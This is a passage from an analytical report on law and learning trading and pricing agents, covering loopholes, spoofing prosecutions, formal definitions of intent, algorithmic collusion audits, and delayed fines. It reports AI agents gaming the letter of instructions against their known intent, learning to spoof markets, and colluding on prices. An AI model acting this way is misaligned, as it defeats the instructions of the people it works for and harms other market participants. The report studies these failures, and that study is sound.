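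The word "legally" gives less protection than it seems to, because the agent still needs some version of Γ to determine what is legal. Suppose a market offers 1,000 unlawful strategies that each earn more than any lawful one, and Γ correctly flags all but ten of them, or 99%. An ordinary trader might never find any of those ten, but a thorough search for the highest return will end at one of them.

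Some strategies that get past Γ will be plain offences that it failed to detect, and a better Γ would catch those. A true loophole is harder to deal with because the conduct complies with the text of the law, so even a program that applied the text perfectly would let it through.

Language models can interpret ambiguous rules without having them translated into code. Schneier thought the difficulty of that translation would protect many human systems for a while. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal and then an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it.

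In one test, a model acted as a tax agent trying to minimise a client's tax. For example, a law might set a 30% rate for anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10% for everyone else. A client who lives elsewhere, is unmarried and has donated pays 30% if the condition means "(Texas and married) or donated", and 10% if it means "Texas and (married or donated)". The researchers also swapped the two rates. A model that always read the law the same way would get the low rate in only one version, whereas a model exploiting the loophole would change its reading to get the low rate both times. On ambiguities of this type, Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the loophole more than the other models did.

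In another test, a model was told to keep as many of its possessions, such as gold rings, as possible, and a user then asked it for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one item. When the researchers asked it separately what such a user wanted, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

The ring test is the more worrying of the two. The invented tax law was ambiguous, so a human adviser might also have chosen the cheaper reading. In the ring test, the model could identify the intended meaning but acted on a different one. These models are now old, several others did not behave this way, and the goal came from a prompt rather than from training on profit. Still, the result shows that a model can understand what an instruction means and not act on that meaning.

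### Can a reward do what a court does?

Courts can deal with loopholes by interpreting a law in the light of its purpose, and many countries have general anti-avoidance rules that let the authorities disregard an arrangement whose main point is to avoid tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that parties to a dispute who twist the words of a law still need an argument that will persuade a court, and that courts are in principle committed to reading the law cooperatively.

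The authorities can sometimes act quickly. A 2017 US law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onwards, so people tried to pay their 2018 taxes in 2017. According to Schneier, the tax authority ruled before the end of that year that this mostly didn't work.

A designer could imitate an anti-avoidance rule by adding a penalty for conduct that defeats the purpose of a law. But "defeats the purpose" is an open standard, so Γ would have to include a judge to apply it. A human judge would be far too slow to review every step of training. A model that imitates a human judge would be fast enough, but the agent could learn to exploit the model's mistakes, just as it could exploit gaps in a text.

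Courts also have the advantage that a judge sees the finished scheme before deciding whether it is lawful, and the decision applies to the people who devised it, whereas a designer has to settle the reward before the agent finds the scheme. The designer can correct the reward and retrain the agent once somebody notices the loophole, but by then the first scheme has already made money. Schneier warns that some loopholes may be too complicated for people to recognise.

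Broad penalties also have a drawback, because a reward that punished anything resembling avoidance would discourage lawful conduct close to the legal limit, including the honest cancellations that traders make all day. Hart describes every legal system as a compromise between certainty, which lets people apply the rules for themselves, and flexibility, which leaves hard questions open until they arise.

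Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, looks for a solution in the agent's attitude to law. Hart distinguished people who obey only to avoid punishment from those who take an "internal point of view" and use the law as a standard for judging their own conduct. Kolt suggests that an agent with an internal point of view might respect the spirit of a law as well as its letter, and argues that relying on sanctions "will surely fail" in Schneier's scenario.

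"Surely" is too strong, because a court that strikes down a scheme makes it less profitable, and an agent whose training reflected that loss would have less reason to choose it. But this deterrent works only if the loss reaches the agent's training, and no court can strike down a scheme nobody has noticed. Kolt's alternative is also unproven. Kolt calls it an open question whether researchers can build an agent with an internal point of view, and adds that AI agents tend to game the measurements researchers might use to check.

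## How can a rule about intent or agreement apply to a program?

A court in a spoofing case must decide what somebody intended, whatever attitude to the law a designer builds into an agent. With human traders, courts infer intent from what the trader did and said. When a program placed the orders, courts have examined the intent of the people who wrote or commissioned it. This works well if those people wanted a program that would spoof, but much less well if they only wanted profit.

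### A program built as a decoy

The American ban on spoofing carries criminal penalties, and a knowing violation is a felony. The CFTC reads the ban as requiring intent "beyond recklessness", which leaves out accidental, negligent and even reckless trading. By recklessness it means conduct so far below ordinary care that one can hardly believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. A neighbouring provision, on the closing period in which an exchange sets its settlement price, does cover recklessness. So a firm that recklessly runs a program with misleading bids could break the law at the close and not in the morning. (A single order is enough for spoofing if the intent is there. The CFTC does not require a pattern.)

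The first criminal conviction for spoofing involved two programs that Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned in 2011. They placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018) describes one round in copper. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32,755, above the market price, then placed large bids at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750. The apparent demand brought in a buyer for the five contracts. He then ran the scheme in reverse, with large offers to sell, and bought five contracts at 32,750. In about three months he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million. He received a 36-month prison sentence.

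The programs cancelled a large order when a short time had passed (usually some milliseconds), when the small order traded, or when anyone traded against even part of a large order. Coscia argued that traders cancel orders all the time, and that some lawful orders have cancellation built in, such as fill-or-kill orders, which are cancelled unless they trade in full at once. The appeal court answered that a lawful trader cancels only if something happens after placing the order, whereas Coscia intended from the start not to trade the large ones. His three cancellation rules were also conditions, but together they covered nearly everything that could happen to an order.

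The trading record supported the same conclusion. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* doubts that those figures would have been enough alone, because the court also relied on testimony from Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. At the hearing, one of the appeal judges pointed to this testimony as critical to showing intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017). The National Law Review's *7th Circuit Affirms 1st Conviction Spoofing* adds that the court did not list factors for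 future cases.

Suppose a firm trains an agent like Byrd's unconstrained trader, which learned to spoof when rewarded only for profit. Nobody asked for a decoy, so the prosecutor has no witness like Jeremiah Park. The code contains a learning method and a table of numbers, but no cancellation rules. The prosecutor still has the trading record, which might look just like Coscia's. Byrd thinks this kind of inadvertent spoofing may not be a violation under the CFTC's guidance, although a human trader could hardly spoof by accident.

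### A rule about effects

Under Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, an order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The article's examples include algorithmic strategies and the cancelling of orders. This part of the definition concerns an order's effect on the market and doesn't mention intent. A trader can escape it only by showing both a legitimate reason and conformity with a market practice that the regulator has accepted. Intent does matter in criminal law, where a companion directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

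This rule could plausibly apply to Byrd's agent. A regulator would point to the fast traders who reacted to the agent's bids and overpaid, and would not need to find a purpose in the table.

Coscia insisted that his orders were real, since anybody could trade against them and some people did. A bid that anyone can accept is a false signal only if the bidder is less willing to buy than the bid suggests, and willingness sounds a lot like intent. The regulator can avoid this problem by judging conduct instead. If an agent cancels nearly all its large bids before anyone can accept them, and sells at the higher prices they cause, its bids are a poor guide to its demand, whatever produced them. The drawback is that honest high-speed dealers, who also cancel most of their orders, would have to explain themselves more often.

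### When neither the owner nor the program was meant to spoof

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, considers how criminal law might apply to the owner of a program. An owner who uses a program to commit a crime is guilty, as they would be with any other tool. If the program learned the prohibited behaviour by itself, the owner did not use it for that purpose. Treating the owner as an accessory, somebody who helps or encourages another's crime, would require a main offender, and a program cannot be one because it is not a legal person.

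Intent poses a harder problem in spoofing than in a killing by a machine. People can agree that a death has occurred while disputing who is to blame, but whether a machine's cancellation of an order is unlawful at all depends on the purpose behind it.

Ashton describes how a court dealt with an ordinary program in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a civil case from Singapore. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange left its order book almost empty, and a dealer's program traded at about 250 times the going rate. The dealer's programmer had set that price nine months earlier as a fallback for a market with no data. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the people on the other side had made a mistake and that the dealer knew about it. Because the program was deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), the court asked what the programmer had known when writing it. The court could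 not establish that the programmer knew the price would only ever be accepted by mistake, so it rejected the exchange's argument.

The same inquiry would clear most firms that use a learning agent, because their programmers wrote a training method and knew nothing about the strategy it would find. Whether the program is deterministic matters little here. Once training stops, a table of values can be as deterministic as the dealer's program, even though no person chose its entries.

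### Defining intent so that a program can have it

One response is to define intent precisely and then look for it in the program. A trial judge in an English murder case told the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he had intended. An investigator can do something like this with a program, and can also copy it and run the copy in a different situation.

Lawyers distinguish direct intent, where the result is the person's purpose, from oblique intent, where the result is a virtually certain side effect. If someone blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance, the payout is the purpose and the passengers' deaths are a side effect, but English law can treat both as intended. Direct intent also covers the means a person uses to achieve their purpose. In a 1960 case, a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public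 official.

Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, can foresee by its own estimate that its action may cause the result, and aims at the result. The aim can be explicit, or it can be implicit if another available action was less likely to cause the result.

Byrd's trader easily meets the first condition but has trouble with the third. Its table contains estimates of future profit and no predictions of events, so it has no estimate of whether a bid will raise the price. Ashton recognises this problem with "model-free" learners but replies that they plan implicitly, because future rewards feed back into the values of earlier actions. That is true, but a single figure for future profit does not identify which event produced the profit.

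The implicit aim clause is also very broad. An honest purchase is more likely than doing nothing to raise a price, so a buyer who foresaw the rise would count as intending it. Ashton defends the clause as describing how courts already infer purpose from conduct, but admits that a vehicle that minimised every bad outcome might never drive at all.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intent in terms of what would have happened otherwise. As Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) report it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends an outcome if it means to influence the relevant feature of the world and the outcome is the best one its policy might lead to. They found a flaw in this definition. Suppose an app earns most when its user happens to fall asleep with it running. The app cannot cause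 this, but under the definition it is the only outcome the app intends. Similarly, a spoofing trader would intend a spontaneous rally that it had no part in, and not the smaller rise that its own bids produced.

Ward and colleagues' replacement is easier to apply. An agent intends an outcome if, once that outcome is guaranteed anyway, some other course of action would serve it just as well. Write π for the policy the agent follows and π′ for an alternative. The outcome is a candidate for intent if

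expected reward of π ≤ expected reward of π′, with the outcome held as π would have made it

A further condition requires the smallest set of outcomes that makes this true, which keeps out irrelevant ones.

### Would the trader still place its bids?

The invented trade from the beginning of the report can serve as a test. The spoofer buys 1,000 shares at $100.01, pushes the price up with false bids, sells at $100.10 and makes $90. Without the bids it would have lost $20. Suppose it placed three false bids of 1,000 shares each, and they stand at $100.08 when it sells.

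Suppose every bid were certain to trade. The spoofer would buy 3,000 more shares at $100.08, and the price would fall back to $99.99 once the false demand had gone. It would lose $270 on those shares and $180 overall. It would lose only $20 by not bidding, so it would stop bidding. A trader who thinks the stock is worth $100.05 and bids $99.97 would welcome the same guarantee.

This test separates the two clear cases, but some innocent traders would fail it. A company that needs 1,000 shares may bid for 3,000, hoping to get enough. If every bid were sure to trade, it would bid for only 1,000. The test shows that the trader did not want the bids to trade in full, but not why.

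Ward and colleagues' definition comes closer to identifying the reason. In each row below, one outcome of the spoof is guaranteed even though the trader places no false bids. The figures exclude exchange charges.

| Outcome guaranteed | Profit without false bids | Did the spoofer intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$20 | – |
| Other traders raise their bids to $100.10 | $90 | Yes |
| The fast traders lose money | −$20 | No |

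The spoofer intended the price rise, because it would have no use for the bids if the rise were guaranteed. It did not intend the victims' losses, which earn it nothing in themselves. That is correct for direct intent, but a definition limited to direct intent is too lenient. In Ward and colleagues' own example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's car. Under their definition, he did not intend to destroy the car. Ashton expects algorithms to do most of their harm through side effects like this. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds definitions that cover such side effects to two existing formal accounts of intent. These definitions can be applied without knowing what the agent is maximising.

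The American statute covers bids placed with the intent to cancel them, so we can compare the spoof with a policy that places the same false bids but never withdraws them. Someone would sell to this policy as the price fell, and it would lose the same $180 overall. If the bids were guaranteed not to trade, it would make $90, as much as the spoof. The spoofer therefore intended the bids to go unfilled, and it cancelled them to achieve that.

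An honest trader who withdraws a stale bid also intends it to go unfilled, but has this intention less often than a spoofer. Ward and colleagues attach each intention to particular settings, or ways chance events might turn out. The honest trader intends the bid to go unfilled only in settings where the market has moved against it, while the spoofer does so in nearly all settings. This distinction is very close to the one the appeal court drew for Coscia, which is encouraging because the definition was written without spoofing in mind.

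The calculation assumes a trader that responds to the guarantee, but Byrd's trained agent might not. None of the seven facts in its state records whether a bid is sure to trade. If the trained agent is put in a market where every bid trades, with its learning switched off, it will keep bidding and losing money. Ward and colleagues discuss a video-game agent that was similarly inflexible. It was trained with a reward for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it never intended to get the coin.

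By that reasoning, a rigid spoofer has no intent to cancel, which would perversely reward rigidity. One can retrain the agent under the guarantee, and it would presumably learn to stop bidding. But then the purpose belongs to the agent and its training process together, and a court would have to accept the combination as the thing on trial. Byrd ran neither version. The nearest evidence is the agent's occasional disastrous losses, which are consistent with its bids being worth placing only while nobody accepted them.

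Language models do respond to changes in a prompt, but the test can give misleading results with them. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 translate French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", the model refused. It more likely refused because the extra sentence drew attention to the danger than because it had been translating to teach the user about explosives and the user already had that knowledge, as the test would suggest. A guarantee that orders will trade could also convey more to a model than the tester intends.

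### Standards that do without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), propose judging AI programs by objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind in them. They compare the programs to agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions of their own. In such situations, the law can already presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can impose a duty of reasonable care or strict liability, which requires no fault. The people and companies who use the program would be legally responsible for it.

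For compensation and regulatory fines, this is the most workable proposal. Nobody has to interpret a table of values, and the firm pays for the risks it creates. The firm also gains no advantage by replacing a human trader, who can have intent, with a program that arguably can't.

A test of reasonable care fits the spoofing statute badly, though. The CFTC has said that even recklessness is not spoofing, so a court could hardly convict for a lack of reasonable care unless Congress changed the law. The presumption about foreseeable consequences has also had problems. Ashton recounts that an English court applied a similar presumption to people in 1961, and that the law soon abandoned it because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. There may be less reason to preserve that line for machines, since they cannot go to prison, but it may still matter for their owners, who can.

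Someone must also decide how much risk is reasonable. Ashton points out that a small risk grows when a machine repeats it. If each order has a one in 1,000 chance of misleading the market, a program that sends 1,000 independent orders has about a 63% chance of misleading it at least once. A careful human trader might never send that many. A limit on the risk per order would allow the program, but a limit on the risk per day might forbid a program that is safer per trade than any person.

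### Looking for the intent in the firm

The remaining option is to keep the rule unchanged and look more closely at what the firm knew. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it. Ashton thinks an agreed definition of intent for algorithms would help, because owners would find it harder to claim they did not know what their program was set to do.

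If a firm runs the guaranteed-execution test, sees its agent stop bidding and deploys it anyway, that decision would be evidence of people's intent, the kind of evidence that convicted Coscia. A firm that refuses to run any test after its own staff have warned about spoofing is in a weaker legal position than it may think. But if a firm tests carefully, finds nothing and turns out to be wrong, no one there intended to spoof, so an intent rule does not cover the conduct, however much money the victims lost. Duties to supervise, which are a different kind of law, can still apply to that firm.

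Making liability depend on what a firm knows also gives the firm a reason to know less. The doctrine of wilful blindness counters this only when a prosecutor can prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

### Agreements that nobody made

Cartel law raises a similar difficulty because it forbids competing firms to agree to keep prices high. In what economists call tacit collusion, each firm watches the others and decides on its own not to undercut them. Customers can pay just as much as they would under a cartel, but there may be no agreement for a court to find.

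Economists define collusion by how firms would behave, and this definition is more useful for programs. Each member of a cartel could gain by cutting its price and taking customers from the rest. The cartel holds because the others would punish the cut, for instance by cutting their own prices, enough to make cheating unprofitable.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple Q-learning programs could collude without communicating. In a simulated market, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response. Many later studies of language models reported high prices or profits and called the result collusion, without testing how the programs responded to a forced price cut.

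In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (October 2026), Tran and Yu showed how badly prices alone can mislead. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to set prices for one of two competing firms. Their price index is 0 at the competitive level, where neither firm can gain by changing only its own price, and 1 at the price a monopolist would choose.

The training runs differed in the model's rival. In some runs the model played against copies of itself. In others it faced a program that repeated the model's last price, a strategy called tit-for-tat. In a third set it faced a cheater, which undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% about half the time and stopped for a while only if the model started a costly price war. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and let the two set prices.

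### Forcing one firm to cheat

To find out whether any firm was enforcing the high prices, the researchers copied the whole market mid-run, including each firm's history and all upcoming random numbers. In the copy, they forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, then let both versions continue, so any later difference between the two came from the cut.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period, but stays at 1.81 in the version without the cut, it has matched the whole cut and its response is 1.00. If it stays at 1.81 in both versions, its response is 0.00. Matching part of a cut proves little, because a firm that only wants the most profit this period would have a response of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response, and check that the cut ended up costing the firm that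 made it money.

These results are for pairs of copies. The three middle columns come from one seed (one independent training run) for each kind of training.

| Rival during training | Price index | Profit index | Response to a price cut | Seeds that enforce high prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | None |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 4 of 9 |

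The last two rows have practically the same prices and profits, so a regulator who saw only those would take both pairs for cartels, or neither. In the tit-for-tat row, a firm that cut its price by 10% gained 0.39 of one period's competitive profit over the next several periods, and the other firm never reacted. The models had learned to avoid punishment and kept avoiding it when no one was left to punish them. In the cheater row, the rival matched the cut in full and kept its price down, and the firm that made the cut lost 0.18.

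The copies enforced high prices in four of nine runs, but with so few runs the true share could lie anywhere between 14% and 79%, and in two of the four they did so only narrowly. In three other runs the copies also kept prices high, but a 10% price cut was profitable. In the last two, they undercut each other into a price war. Enforcement was weak even where it occurred. In re-runs, cuts of up to 5% were profitable although the rival matched them, partly because the pair had settled above the monopoly price, while cuts of 20% lost money.

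The models learned to match price cuts because matching raised their reward in the next period, though it never stopped the cheater during training. A price war would have stopped the cheater, but the models tried one so rarely, between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 chances, that they never learned to use it. Enforcement appeared after training, as a by-product, when a model competed against its own copy. So even a pair of models that meets the economists' test for a cartel may not meet a legal test that requires a purpose.

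The audit also changes how to read the trading results. Q-learning traders in Tran and Yu's simulated market held back their orders and earned much of what a cartel would, because they had stopped trying aggressive orders too early. Random noise had made those orders look bad during training. The result looks like collusion, but when the researchers forced one trader to trade more aggressively, the others did not react and the extra trading was profitable.

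What agents write about their plans turned out to be weak evidence of what they do, so a prosecutor could not prove much by finding "price war" in an agent's notes. In one set of pricing runs, GPT-5.2, prompted but not specially trained, mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and matched price cuts. Other models wrote about retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

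### What a forced price cut can prove in law

A positive result is good evidence that a rival's reactions keep the price up, and that prices would probably fall if those reactions stopped. It is not evidence of an agreement, because two firms could each buy the same model, never communicate, and still end up in the cheater row of the table. Under a law that requires an agreement, the audit might help confirm one that other evidence already suggests, but it can't prove one on its own. It could be more useful in a case about knowledge, since a firm that has seen a positive result can no longer claim to be surprised by its high prices.

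A negative result does not completely clear anyone. Tran and Yu force a price cut that lasts one period, so their test would miss a strategy that punishes only long or repeated cuts. The results depend on details that firms can change. When the researchers multiplied all prices by ten, some of the pairs stopped charging high prices. The method also needs a market that someone can copy. To test a program already in use, an investigator would have to build a replica or compare similar real markets. The results would be less certain, and the firm's lawyers would dispute them by pointing to differences from the program's actual market.

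The pairs in the tit-for-tat row charge slightly more than the monopoly price with no agreement and no punishment, and their customers are no better off than under an enforced cartel. A rule about agreements does not cover these firms, and neither would a new rule about punishment. A rule about effects could cover them, but applying it would require deciding what price a firm should have charged, which competition law generally tries to avoid. Tran and Yu note that an enforced cartel calls for a different response from prices that stay high because agents misread their market. For the tit-for-tat pairs, retraining one firm to notice that a price cut is profitable might be enough.

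## Can a penalty that arrives years later change what an agent learns?

Even if a regulator proves an offence and sanctions the firm, the sanction can change what an agent learns only if it reaches the agent's training. In real spoofing cases, sanctions have come years after the trading orders that led to them.

### How late the penalties come

Coscia's programs ran for ten weeks, from 8 August to 18 October 2011 (CFTC, 2013). The CFTC issued its order on 22 July 2013, and Coscia and his firm had to give up $1.4 million in profits, pay a penalty of another $1.4 million and stop trading for a year. The criminal case took much longer. According to Ripple (2017), the appeal judge in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Coscia was indicted in October 2014 and tried in October 2015. The appeal court upheld his conviction in August 2017, almost six years after the last trade.

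Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, used an automated program to spoof the market in futures on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. He admitted doing so from at least January 2009 (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) dates his last spoof orders to 17 April 2015, four days before his arrest, and reports that in November 2016 a court ordered him to pay $38.6 million. A criminal court sentenced him only in January 2020, to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

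JPMorgan agreed to a record $920 million settlement, which the CFTC (2020) announced on 29 September 2020. It consisted of a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million in compensation for victims and $172.0 million in profits the bank had to give up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million* dates the spoofing on the bank's precious metals desk to between March 2008 and August 2016.

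| | Conduct | Order to pay | Delay from first act | Delay from last act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Aug–Oct 2011 | July 2013 | 1 year 11 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Sarao | Jan 2009–Apr 2015 | Nov 2016 | 7 years 10 months | 1 year 7 months |
| JPMorgan | Mar 2008–Aug 2016 | Sept 2020 | 12 years 6 months | 4 years 1 month |

### What discounting does to a fine

An RL agent multiplies a reward that lies n steps in the future by γⁿ. JPMorgan paid about four years after its last spoof orders, which is 1,008 trading days at 252 a year. For an agent that makes one decision a day with a discount factor of 0.99, the weight of the fine is

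0.99¹⁰⁰⁸ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%

The $920 million is therefore worth about $37,000 when discounted to the day of the last false order, and less than a hundredth of a cent when discounted to the day of the first, twelve and a half years before the settlement.

A factor of 0.99 a day is equivalent to an interest rate of nearly 1,160% a year, and no bank values money that way. A firm that discounts at 5% a year would still treat the fine as a loss of about $757 million. Designers choose the factor to make learning easier, not to reflect how the firm values money. A lower factor lets the agent ignore distant rewards that it has little chance of predicting.

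Many trading agents also decide far more often than once a day. With one decision a second and a trading day of six and a half hours, four years contain about 23.6 million steps. The weight of the fine then has more than 100,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Discounting at this rate reduces $920 million to less than a cent within 42 minutes.

The designer can raise the discount factor, but it would have to be about 0.99999997 for the fine to keep half its weight over those four years. Every value the agent learns would then be a sum over tens of millions of later rewards, nearly all unrelated to the action being valued. The agent would need an enormous amount of experience to detect that action's effect in the noise.

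### Which action was the fine for?

Byrd's agents train for only ten days, so they would never be fined, whatever the discount factor. The simulation would have to run a hundred times as long for even one fine to arrive.

Suppose the simulation runs long enough for the fine to arrive, and the designer removes discounting. The fine arrives on a day when the agent happens to hold some stock and is doing nothing. Q-learning corrects one entry after each step, so it lowers the entry for doing nothing in that state. Even at 0.1, the lowest learning rate Byrd allows, this one correction would cut the entry by about $92 million. Later corrections would pass some of the loss back to the entries for actions that tend to lead to that state. But the seven facts that make up the state do not include what the agent did four years earlier, so the table cannot connect the fine with the false bids.

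Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and real spoofing makes it very hard. Ripple describes a scheme in which Coscia completed a full round of buying and selling in about two-thirds of a second and repeated it tens of thousands of times. The $2.8 million he owed the CFTC comes to about $6 for each of his 450,000 large orders. An agent that spread the penalty evenly over everything it had done in those weeks would penalise its honest orders as much as its false ones.

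JPMorgan's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) attributes the conduct to ten traders on the metals desk and five on the desk for U.S. government debt. If these fifteen traders had been learning agents, the bank would also have had to divide the penalty among them before any of them could learn from it.

An agent could in principle learn the connection between spoofing and later fines from many long histories, with and without spoofing, some ending in fines. A simulator can produce those histories, but there are only a handful of real cases a year, each with different facts.

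### How large would the fine have to be?

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of when a penalty deters. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. If we count only money, a sanction deters when

p × F > g

where p is the probability of the sanction, F is its size and g is the gain from the offence. Becker's own version uses utility, which allows for people who dislike risk and for punishments such as prison. The simple version suits an RL agent better than it suits most people, because an expected sum of money is exactly what a trading agent maximises.

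The three settlements give a rough idea of how likely a penalty must be to deter spoofing. If the profits the offenders had to give up measure their gains, Coscia paid the CFTC twice what he gained, so the money alone would deter a similar trader only if the chance of paying were above 50%. Sarao paid three times his gain, so the threshold falls to 33%. For JPMorgan it is about 19%. These figures leave out prison, trading bans and penalties from other authorities. Nobody knows the actual chance of a sanction, since spoofers who escape notice don't appear in the records.

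In Byrd's market, the unconstrained agent earned $61,359 a day more than the agent that could not spoof. With a delay, the condition becomes p × γⁿ × F > g, and it gives the smallest fine that would deter one day of spoofing:

| Chance of a sanction | Paid at once | Paid 1,008 days later, γ = 0.99 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $61,359 | $1.54 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $613,590 | $15.4 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $6.1 million | $154 billion |

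So this agent would still spoof if a regulator were certain to fine it the whole of JPMorgan's settlement for a single day of spoofing. It earns about $42,000 a day more than even the version Byrd trained to avoid spoofing, and it values the fine at only $37,000.

A patient firm would reach the opposite conclusion. It would gain $129 million by running the spoofing agent for about 2,100 trading days, the length of time JPMorgan's metals desk spoofed. An eventual fine of $920 million would outweigh that gain if the chance of paying it were above 14%. The same law can therefore deter an agent's owners without affecting the agent.

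Under Becker's condition, only the product of p and F matters, so a government could save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. This works badly on an agent that learns by trial and error, because the agent has to experience a fine before it can respond to one. If each day of spoofing carries a one in 1,000 chance of an immediate fine, an agent that trains for ten days has about a 1% chance of being fined. The other 99% of agents learn as if there were no fine, however large it is.

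Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment has more effect than changing its severity, and adds that none of the prominent theories of crime explains why. The reason is debated for human offenders, but the arithmetic above is enough to explain the effect in a learning agent.

### Two experiments with fines

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues tested how fines affect the best strategy for a trader that can spoof. Their trader moves between levels of portfolio growth towards a target, and at one point it can't buy what it needs because too few people are selling. Spoofing can move this obstacle out of the way. Most trades reduce the reward by 1, reaching the target adds 1, and the discount factor is 0.95.

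Without fines, spoofing was among the best actions at most levels. From one such level, a spoofer reached the target in two steps, while an honest trader needed four. When fines raised the cost of manipulative actions to as much as 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofs less reliable was less effective. Spoofing was still among the best actions at some levels even when a spoof moved the obstacle only one time in ten.

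The fine in this model is certain and immediate. With the same discount factor, a fine that came 100 steps later would have to be about 765 to deter the trader equally. But no late fine could work in this model, because the trader reaches its target within a few steps and the calculation stops there. The researchers also computed the best policy directly from a full description of the market, including the fines, so the trader never had to discover the fine.

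*Law Enforcement in Norm-Governed Learning Agents* (Riveret, Contissa and colleagues, 2013) simulates road traffic with agents that do learn from experience. Each agent chooses how carefully to act. High care earns 5, medium care earns 10 and negligence earns 16, but carelessness causes accidents whose cost falls on others. After 100 steps, a law comes into force that requires high care. The police catch every violation while they are watching, and fine the violator 30. Negligence earns 11 more than high care, so by Becker's condition the police must watch more than 11/30 of the time, or about 37%, to deter negligence.

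The agents obeyed the law when the police watched 40% of the time, but not at 20%. At 34%, slightly below the calculated threshold, most agents could still end up acting with care, because chance clusters of inspections sometimes drove them away from negligence.

Riveret and colleagues then made the police a learning agent too. The police agent monitored the others heavily when the law came in, and they soon became careful. With fewer violations to fine, it cut back its surveillance, yet most agents continued to take care. Riveret and colleagues attribute this to the "inertia of learning". This is probably because an agent that has almost stopped trying negligence rarely finds out that negligence has become safe.

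Surveillance settled at about 34%, only slightly below the 37% that the calculation requires, and the results come from a few typical runs. The fines were also immediate, so the experiment tests the frequency of penalties, not their delay. It does give a reason to concentrate penalties at the start of training. But inertia can also work against the law, because an agent that has profited from spoofing for years before its first fine may be slow to stop.

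### Bringing the penalty forward

The most direct remedy is to charge the agent an estimate of the penalty as soon as it acts:

new reward = profit − p × F

Suppose a day of spoofing carries a 10% chance of an eventual $2 million fine. If the firm deducts the expected fine from the agent's reward that same day, the agent loses $200,000, which is more than the $61,359 it gains, and the delay no longer matters. But the firm has to estimate the chance of a fine, and it makes more money in the short run if its estimate is too low. It also needs a way to recognise the false bids that day, before any court has looked at them. Byrd's reward shaping follows this approach but uses a detector's score instead of an estimated fine.

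A firm could instead keep its old trading records and correct them after a ruling. If a court finds in 2020 that certain orders from 2016 were spoofs, the firm can replace the recorded profit on those orders with a loss and retrain the agent. Q-learning can learn from stored experience, and because the loss is now recorded with the orders that caused it, discounting does not shrink it.

Relabelling past actions requires a ruling that specifies which ones were illegal. Sarao admitted to the CFTC that he had successfully manipulated the market on at least 12 days, which narrows the search. But on one of those days, 6 May 2010, his program modified its orders more than 81,000 times, according to the CFTC, and somebody would still have to decide which of those changes to relabel. Relabelling also comes too late for the victims and covers only the kinds of spoofing that a court has already seen.

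Firms can act on warnings before a court rules. The CFTC found that JPMorgan's brokerage arm failed to stop the spoofing despite internal surveillance alerts, inquiries from the exchange and the regulator, and allegations from one of the bank's own traders. A firm that trains agents could use such warnings as provisional labels years before a settlement, but it would need to check them first because some would be false alarms.

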